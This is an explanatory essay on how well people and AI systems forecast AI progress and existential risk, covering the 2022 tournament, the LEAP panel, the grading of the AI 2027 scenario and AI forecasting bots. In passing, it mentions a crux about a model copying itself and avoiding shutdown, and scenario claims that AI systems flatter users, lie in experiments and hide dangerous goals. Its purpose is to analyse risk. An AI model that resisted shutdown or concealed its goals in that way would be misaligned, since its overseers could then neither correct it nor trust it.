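It's also hard to say whom the participants represent. About 500 people applied as experts, and analysts chose among them based on their publications and work history. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common. Karger thinks some of the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part. Three superforecasters told him they didn't want to join because they thought the experts were wrong.

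### What happened by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the scores.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

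The equal totals conceal opposite errors. On AI, both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| AI outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
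| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

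In all of these cases, the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did. The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI and less accurate on climate. They may have done better on AI because they understood it better, or because specialists tend to be optimistic about the technology they study and AI happened to progress quickly. We can't distinguish these explanations using four outcomes that all depend on the same trend. Later forecasts of AI progress provide a better test.

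Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Part of the reason is that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, so predicting no change scored well. Combining the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The combined forecast may have been slightly better than assuming no change, but it was no better than extending the trend.

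The institute then compared each person's short-range accuracy with their estimates of the long-range risks. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so more accurate forecasters were about as worried as less accurate ones. In 2024, before the scoring, Karger had told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the picture would probably be unclear.

### How much can a zero correlation show?

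The comparison had enough people to detect a strong relationship. With 169 participants, the margin of error on a correlation is about ±0.15 (2/√169). If all of them contributed scores, a result near zero makes a correlation of 0.4 between the measured scores very implausible.

But the measurements were noisy, and noise hides relationships. Let a be the reliability of the accuracy scores, meaning the share of the variation in them that reflects lasting skill and not luck, and let b be the corresponding share for the risk estimates. A true correlation r would then appear as about

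r√(ab).

If a is 0.3 and b is 0.7, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as about 0.14, which is within the margin of error. The value of a may well be low, because there were only 38 questions and several depended on the same trends. If the forecasters' scores on any two questions had a correlation of 0.2, the 38 questions would be worth only about 4.5 independent ones.

The risk estimates are also less reliable because people find very small probabilities hard to express. The institute asked members of the public about extinction caused by AI, and their median answer was 2%. When it showed them the probabilities of some rare events and asked again, the median was one in 30 million, or 600,000 times lower. Karger later found that several people were just choosing the lowest number on offer. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities, so the effect is probably smaller for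 them, but nobody had tested this when Karger was interviewed.

The participants were also similar in ways that limited the test. Nearly all were much better forecasters than the public, so their range of skill was narrow, as it was among DellaVigna and Pope's academics. And people who disagreed about extinction mostly agreed about the next few years. When Karger compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, he found that their typical forecasts differed much on few short-range questions. Since people who give the same answers get the same score, short-range accuracy could do little to distinguish participants with different views about 2100.

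A more basic limitation is that the institute could compare accuracy only with people's opinions about long-range risk, and nobody knows yet which of these opinions are right. If the true risk of some disaster is 5%, two accurate forecasters might say 4% and 6%, and two inaccurate ones 1% and 9%. Each pair averages 5%, so accuracy has no correlation with how high the estimate is, even though the accurate forecasters are much closer to the truth.

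In this tournament, the more accurate participants were neither more nor less worried than the others. The tournament therefore gives no support for believing the superforecasters' 0.38% because of their better records, and little for preferring the experts' 3% because the experts did better on AI benchmarks. Short-range accuracy may still be useful for judging long-range risks, since this result doesn't show otherwise.

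Other groups with excellent records also disagree with the superforecasters. A reader of the institute's announcement noted that several of the strongest performers in a separate annual contest gave higher estimates of AI risk than the typical superforecaster. One was the team Samotsvety, thirteen of whose forecasters put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier catastrophe. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 2% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI. The two questions differ, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap. The reader admitted that these were only a few examples and that shared communities might explain the pattern. Even so, someone who trusts the forecasters with the best short-range records still has to choose between very different estimates.

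More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The 2030 results will show whether people who forecast well over two or three years also do so over eight, but not whether their forecasts for 2100 are right.

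### Twenty-two people look for the source of their disagreement

Some critics of the tournament thought its participants had too many subjects to cover and had not taken each other's arguments about AI seriously enough. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project on AI alone. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

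Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other 11 were AI experts worried about the risk, whom the institute found through Open Philanthropy's staff and the effective altruism community. It chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between them was wider than in the tournament. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, online and in video calls. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours, compared with 31 for the typical worried participant.

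The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six members who lowered their estimates said this was because policymakers and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed.

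The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. They wanted questions that would resolve by 2030, so that events could settle at least part of the argument. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The pair of participants in the middle of the range disagreed by 22.7 percentage points. The institute calculated that learning the answer would reduce this gap, on average, to about 21.5 points, a reduction of about 5%.

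An average can hide a large change in one direction. According to Karger, the sceptics gave this finding only about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. To be consistent, they would have to lower their estimate only to about 0.09% if the finding didn't occur. Even at 1%, their estimate would be far below the other group's.

Several cruxes together might have a larger effect than any one alone. The institute asked about them one at a time because 30 yes-or-no questions have more than a billion possible combinations of answers. People may also be wrong about how they would react to future events. These are good reasons not to treat 5% as a limit on what evidence could achieve by 2030. But some of the most debated subjects, such as AI's near-term economic effects, were weak cruxes.

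One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would have changed their minds by 2030. The institute thinks this is mainly because, if people they trust changed their minds, it would suggest that those people had learned something surprising. Deferring to peers in this way is reasonable, but it works badly if everyone is waiting for someone else to change their mind first.

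Much of the disagreement was about timing. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work, and the worried group gave 88%. For a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave 30% and the worried group 40%. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by about 2045, and the sceptics by about 2450.

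They also started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group thought that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as humans were for many large mammals. Assuming slow change helps forecasters on questions that resolve within six months, because the world usually does change slowly over that period. We would therefore expect someone who makes that assumption to have an excellent short-range record, whether or not it will still be true when AI is far more capable.

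The difference in numbers may matter less for policy than it seems. One sceptic wrote that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying, since both are far too high. Karger suspects that people whose risk estimates differ tenfold would still support many of the same measures, such as making AI companies liable for harm. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts both named AI as a priority for extra resources, even though their estimates of the danger differed widely.

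## Who has forecast AI progress best, and what else does that show about them?

The 2022 tournament had only four scored questions about AI, too few to show who understands AI progress best. Forecasters have since answered many more, and AI has advanced fast enough to settle some of them within months.

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members make new forecasts every month for three years. The panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts are computer scientists, economists and people who work at AI companies or on AI policy. The questions cover test scores, investment, electricity use, hiring, new drugs and AI's effect on society by 2040.

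In the first three rounds, superforecasters and experts gave statistically indistinguishable answers to 69% of the questions that could show faster or slower progress. Where they differed, the superforecasters usually expected less progress. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of comparisons. The experts' forecasts differed little by profession. The institute compared every pair of professions on every such question and found a significant difference in 7.8% of cases, and chance alone would produce about 5%.

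On the few questions resolved so far, everyone mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a late-2025 survey that included a question about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had solved three of the 15 between them. The jump was therefore smaller than it looks, but the score still came about five years ahead of the median forecast.

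In the spring of 2026 the institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast METR's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model's horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

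These results don't separate the groups much, but the superforecasters have changed their minds more than the others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers given nine months apart about AI's impact by 2040, on a ten-point scale. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points, the experts' by 0.20 and the public's by 0.07. Superforecasters now expect AI to handle eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts do. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters expected AI to beat top human forecasters on ForecastBench in 2028, experts in 2030 and the public in 2033. Even 2028 may be too late, since de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports probable parity by July 2026. The superforecasters' 2022 forecasts are therefore an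 outdated reason to ignore their views on AI.

On the largest questions, the panel's own later opinions will determine which forecasts were right. For example, members forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. In the first round, they predicted what share of the panel would eventually say that progress by 2030 had been "rapid", and the average expert said 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected it after readers objected. A person could be almost certain that 23% of the panel will choose that answer while thinking the 23% will be wrong, so scoring the forecast measures how well someone predicts their colleagues' opinions.

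### Benjamin Todd marks the forecasts, including his own

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, joined the panel in August 2025. In October 2026 he compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. FrontierMath, which appears in the table below, is a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
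|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most people: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most people: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

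Todd's forecasts for both tests were well above most other people's but still far too low. He had expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030.

In Todd's ranking, AI experts did better than superforecasters and the public, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected what those leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done well. Todd also calls *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, one of the most accurate forecasts.

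This is one participant's review rather than a tournament. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and graded his own, finding three within his stated ranges and two much too slow. He had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so the conclusion that others underestimated AI fits his argument, though he describes his misses plainly. The company leaders are the hardest group to rank because they mostly made remarks in interviews rather than answering the panel's questions. They may also have seen unreleased models, and a chief executive who has watched a model do something in the laboratory can predict its public arrival without unusual forecasting skill.

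A different selection of forecasts gives a different winner. *2025 in AI predictions* grades a collection of public predictions, and most of those about 2025 overestimated AI. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. Another commentator expected AI to score 75% on a test called Humanity's Last Exam, but the best score was 37.2%. People who make striking predictions about the next year tend to expect a lot from it, so this sample is biased towards optimists.

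Deadlines also complicate scoring, because a forecaster who expects an event slightly too early can score much worse than one who expects it decades too late. One person in the collection gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, which gives a Brier score of 0.36. Someone who said 1% would have scored a much better 0.0001, even if they thought the first solution was thirty years away. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the problems the following September.

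Being right about one part of AI also doesn't mean being right about another. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of claims about AI, correctly predicted that no single system would manage more than four of a list of tasks by the end of 2025. But when Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, correctly predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon produce world-class mathematicians, Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

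### Good on benchmarks, worse on consequences

The best evidence on what such accuracy means comes from a forecasting survey for 2025 by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. The survey drew 421 forecasters, mostly through social media and a newsletter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Half of the forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

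| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting point | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
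| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were nearly perfect. The success on FrontierMath was partly luck, because people who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model guessed too low, those who answered afterwards guessed slightly too high, and the errors cancelled. On Cybench, some forecasters thought that AI companies would avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking invites scrutiny.

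The forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside the tests. They expected revenue to be about half of what it was. Some of them may have misread the question, and the starting figure they saw was out of date (the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion). But many said they expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew about 4.8-fold, so they would have been far too low even with the right starting figure.

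They also underestimated biological risk. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Many forecasters had reasoned that AI wouldn't invent new kinds of threats, which seems to have been correct. But the rating could also rise if a model gave enough help to someone with only basic training, and they underestimated how likely that was. They overestimated public concern, expecting far more Americans to be worried than were.

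The forecasters could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified contained it, but only 58% of those for revenue did, so people were overconfident about revenue as well as wrong. They had less past data on revenue and public opinion than on test scores, which probably explains some of the difference. Anyone forecasting the effects of much more capable AI will have even less past data to use.

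Epoch AI then divided the forecasters by when they expected machines to surpass human workers. Across the five benchmarks, those who said 2030 or earlier averaged a score of −0.014, and those who said later averaged 0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual forecasters' scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance 39% of the time. So the two groups' accuracy over the year did not differ detectably, even though they disagreed about one of the most important dates in the debate.

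People who expected human-level AI sooner still tended to predict higher scores. If one group predicts 45%, the other predicts 35%, and the actual score is 40%, both miss by the same amount in opposite directions. If AI had moved much faster or slower that year, one group would have been more accurate than the other. The survey also had few real sceptics, since 90% of the forecasters expected human-level machines by 2040.

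### What does a benchmark score mean?

People can also agree about future benchmark scores and still disagree about the future of AI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a superforecaster who helped write *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and has argued that human-level AI is decades away. At the time of the comparison, Lifland's median date for human-level AI was around 2031. They differ mainly in how much they think high scores reveal about a machine's ability to do real work, rather than in how fast they expect scores to rise.

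RE-Bench shows why people can reasonably disagree about this. Each of its seven problems has a clear goal and a score the model can use to check whether it is improving. A researcher at an AI company works with millions of lines of code, several unfinished projects and no agreed measure of success. A model that beats human experts on RE-Bench might be close to replacing that researcher, or it might be good only at the part of the job that is easy to turn into a test.

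Some invented numbers make the consequence clear. Suppose two forecasters both give a 90% chance that AI will pass a set of programming tests by 2027. The first thinks that if it does, there is an 80% chance that AI will take over most office work by 2035, and the second thinks 20%. For simplicity, assume that neither expects this to happen if AI fails the tests. Their overall probabilities are

0.9 × 0.8 = 72% and 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%.

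In 2027 AI passes the test. Both forecasters get an excellent Brier score of 0.01, and both raise their estimates, to 80% and 20%, so the gap between them grows from 54 percentage points to 60. Ten more tests of the same kind would give them ten more excellent scores without narrowing their disagreement.

To settle their disagreement, Lifland and Erdil need evidence about how scores relate to work. METR ran a randomised trial with early-2025 coding tools and found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI. By 2026 it estimated that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In April 2026, staff at Anthropic put the figure at 4 on average. These figures are much closer to what Lifland and Erdil disagree about, but a range from 1.04 to 4 is consistent with both views.

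Revenue may be more informative than test scores, because customers pay for work. Erdil has said that extrapolating the growth of AI revenue would predict the automation of all remote work within ten years, but he gives this about a 30% chance because he expects growth to slow. Revenue has since beaten most forecasts, which gives someone with Erdil's view a better reason to raise the 30% than FrontierMath results do.

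### A scenario with a reputation behind it

*AI 2027* is the best-known case of a forecasting record making a larger story more credible. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year account of the future of AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander says a reader who missed the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. Kokotajlo later joined OpenAI, left in 2024 after a public dispute, and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) lists "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed it.

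Kokotajlo's 2021 account showed remarkable foresight, but it is hard to say how much. Alexander was recommending a sequel that he had helped write. Readers heard about the account because it had turned out well, and nobody knows how many other people wrote scenarios in 2021 that turned out badly. The account was also more accurate about technology than about society. AI propaganda was one of its themes, and the blog Second Thoughts quotes one of the people behind *AI 2027* as acknowledging that such propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

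The new scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. Its AI systems learn to write code, then take over AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. When they published it, Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI. They put the median somewhat later, because human-level AI could arrive decades after 2027 but only a couple of years before it.

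The AI Futures Project has graded the scenario's pace several times. If the scenario has something happening after 12 months and it takes 16, reality is moving at 75% of the predicted pace. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65%. Counting all 15 predictions equally gives a higher figure, 75%, because seven of them were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

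Three months later the answer changed again, after METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic with access to internal data and staff. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports METR's estimate that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving on a combined index of tests at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the recent speed-up. Since 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, AI's contribution alone would raise the rate to about 1.7 times the old one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would put AI's contribution to its own progress five months ahead of the scenario.

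This is impressive if it holds up, but METR described the 80% as a guess, and the public version of its report leaves out some of the supporting evidence. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests are, the speed-up could range from 1.1 to 2.9. The index is also mostly made up of tests with clear goals and checkable answers, so a sceptic like Erdil could accept the estimate and still question what the scores mean.

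The result surprised the forecasters too. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. That month the three forecasters also disagreed about when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of it happening by April 2030, while Lifland didn't reach 90% until 2070. They had worked on *AI 2027* together, used the same model and seen the same data, yet a reader who wanted to defer to them would have had to choose between their forecasts.

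### Which of its claims have events tested?

Most of the graded claims are about what AI can do and how much revenue it earns. The scenario also makes claims about politics, public opinion and the goals of AI systems, but fewer of these have been graded, and its record on them is worse.

| Claim in *AI 2027* | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Coding agents become useful to AI companies in 2025 and early 2026 | Broadly right |
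| The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026 | Too low: Anthropic was at about $65 billion |
| The leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | Too high: nought to two months in early 2026 |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | Roughly right |
| China merges its AI projects and makes AI a national priority in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
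| The public comes to see AI as a major issue | The largest error, on the survey chosen to measure it |
| AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence in 2027 | Not yet tested |
| AI systems come to have dangerous goals of their own and hide them | Early signs at most |
| Governments' choices then decide between disaster and safety | Not yet tested |

The marks for China and public opinion come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In it, the forecasters doubt that they picked the right survey, because AI seems to them much more prominent than it was a year earlier. They may be right, but people who grade their own predictions can excuse a bad measure more easily than an outsider could.

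The scenario is frightening because of its claims about misalignment. Its early parts hardly test those claims, because the way models behaved in 2025 doesn't show what goals a superintelligent system would have. Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that in 2025 companies would train models to follow a written specification, which was already happening. They also predicted that models would flatter users and sometimes lie in staged experiments, but that no incident in ordinary use would be as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. The AI Futures Project calls the prediction about specifications easy, and names a possible counterexample to the one about incidents, the episode in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler".

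Lifland himself gave the story's version of that a low probability. In *50* (AXRP, 2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, he says that he and his colleagues thought there was perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AI would acquire the particular kind of goal they described. They had to choose some goal in order to tell the story, and any specific one would have been unlikely. The same is true of most details. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening as described given the steps before it, the chance that the whole story happens is

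0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3%.

So if AI systems turn out to have different goals, that won't refute the general worry, and the accuracy of the early chapters doesn't justify trusting the details of the later ones.

Some people who reject the later chapters of *AI 2027* expected the early ones to look right. Matthew Barnett, quoted in *2025 in AI predictions*, thought the scenario would seem correct until around 2029. He also predicted that American economic growth would not exceed 15% in any year up to then, and that the share of people in the labour force would not fall by more than half. Barnett and Kokotajlo disagree about what comes next, but if both expected the first two years to go roughly as they did, those years are little evidence for either view.

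### When slow forecasts count against someone

None of this excuses people who were badly wrong about AI progress. If someone's only argument for not worrying was that AI would remain poor at mathematics and programming for decades, events have proved it wrong. There may be other good reasons not to worry, but that person now has to supply them. A government adviser who recommended waiting because the median researcher expected no major mathematical discoveries by AI before the 2050s should reconsider the advice as well as the forecast date.

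Most of the errors were also underestimates. The experts on the panel, the superforecasters and Todd all underestimated progress in mathematics and programming, and forecasters in the 2022 tournament had also underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters underestimated revenue too, although Todd thinks his own revenue forecast may prove too high. These underestimates aren't independent errors, because the same trend lies behind all of them. But after repeatedly underestimating that trend, forecasters should have noticed and corrected for it.

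Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too low. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he set his forecasts about halfway between the old rate and the new one in case the change was temporary. He also misread the scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it like a rise from 10% to 12%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. Someone who finds the cause of a missed forecast and improves has shown a habit that is valuable on any question. It is more worrying when someone makes the same low forecast each year and explains each time why the latest result doesn't count.

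Forecasts of the pace of AI progress also affect how urgent it is to act, whatever one thinks about AI's goals. Suppose proper outside inspection of AI companies takes two years to set up, and the danger comes from AI that can replace human researchers. The chance that such AI arrives before the inspectors are ready might be 10% if progress is slow and 60% if it is fast. Someone who thinks an arrival without inspectors has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe would put the risk from being unprepared at 0.5% in the slow case and 3% in the fast one. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% would get 0.01% and 0.06%. Fast progress makes the risk six times as large for both of them, but their estimates still differ by a factor of 50.

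Reactions to METR's report also combined a forecast of rapid progress with a call for a pause. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can replace all of a company's researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, and they call for an industry-wide pause. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Quickly, There's No Time*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also predicts very rapid progress, thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Their forecasts of pace deserve serious attention, because people with similar expectations have been closer to the truth than most. But the case for a pause also requires that companies are not on track to make such a system safe, and that a pause would leave the world better prepared. Lifland and colleagues base the first claim on how alignment research is going, and readers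 have to judge that argument separately, because it has not been tested by forecasts of FrontierMath scores or revenue.

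## Can AI systems that forecast well be trusted on strategic questions?

The best AI systems now answer short-range forecasting questions about as accurately as top human forecasters. An AI forecaster is usually a language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, combined with search tools and a program that takes it through a fixed research procedure.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes an AI forecasting system made by the company FutureSearch. Scott Alexander asked it how likely colds were to become half as common in the United States by 2040. It split the research among separate runs of the model, cited 212 sources and gave an estimate of 7% in five minutes, for $8. A rival system from the company Preseen estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because nobody can check the estimates until 2040 and all three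 could share a mistake.

Metaculus runs its own simple bots and publishes their instructions. The model receives a question, the exact terms for resolving it, and a summary of the news. Before giving a probability, it must write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and one scenario for each answer. Metaculus also tells the model that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. The sceptics and worried experts in the 2023 project disagreed about this assumption.

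### How accurate are AI forecasters?

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, contains two kinds of question. A program generates "dataset" questions from series such as share prices and economic statistics. "Market" questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 41% of the time.

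That result doesn't prove that the two are equal. Also, the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 on different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty, and it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

Metaculus avoids this problem by giving people and bots the same questions at the same time. Each season, a team of ten professional forecasters competes against a team of the best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' average score per question against the professionals. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

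| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in the summer was far from statistically significant. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually, down from nine in the spring.

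### What do the tests ask?

Typical questions in the spring tournament were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. All the tournament's questions resolved between January and May.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far favour short-range topics with plenty of data. Its *Not So Fast* adds that even some market questions fit this description, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The objection is sound and also applies to Metaculus, although the company has a commercial reason to doubt that AI can replace its forecasters. The company also cited the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, but that argument is now weaker because the lead has almost disappeared.

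Good Judgment also suspects AI forecasters of copying prediction markets. On market questions, systems can see the current prices, and one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Nobody has established how much the best systems depend on such prices. A system that depends on them would be less reliable on a strategic question such as whether slowing AI development would prevent a catastrophe, which no market can settle.

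### An election and a bad economy

A government considering a policy wants to know what the policy would change. A conditional forecast can mislead it, because the forecast estimates P(Y | X), the probability of an outcome Y if the policy X happens. The causal question is about P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y if someone makes X happen, regardless of the circumstances that normally lead to X.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) illustrates the difference with an election. Suppose someone asks in 2025 whether the American economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. Voters may turn to the Democrats because the economy is already bad under a Republican president, and it may then stay bad. In that case, the answer would be yes even if the Democrats did no harm.

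Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Assume that the winner has no effect on the economy.

| | Economy already bad in 2026 | Economy good in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this situation | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the Democrats win | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of a bad economy in 2027, whoever wins | 70% | 20% |

The chance of a bad economy given a Democratic win is

(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 53%.

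The same calculation for a Republican win gives about 33%. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but a voter who read the 20-point gap as the effect of voting Democratic would be wrong, because the true effect is zero.

AI policy has the same problem. Governments are more likely to slow AI development after a frightening accident, when the technology may be more dangerous. A good forecaster could therefore give a higher chance of catastrophe if governments impose a slowdown than if they don't, even if the slowdown makes everyone safer.

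One remedy is to compare only cases that share the same circumstances. Among the cases where the economy was already bad, the chance of a bad economy in 2027 is 70% whoever wins, so the false effect disappears. Alexander reports that experts suggested having AI systems do this with many circumstances at once. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which would exhaust a human forecaster but cost an AI user only a bit more money. At least one company is trying something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method requires someone to think of all the important circumstances. It also gives wrong answers if they include a circumstance that the policy itself changes. For example, if the election affects the economy through interest rates, comparing only cases with the same interest rates after the election would hide that effect.

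### Replaying a game of Freeciv

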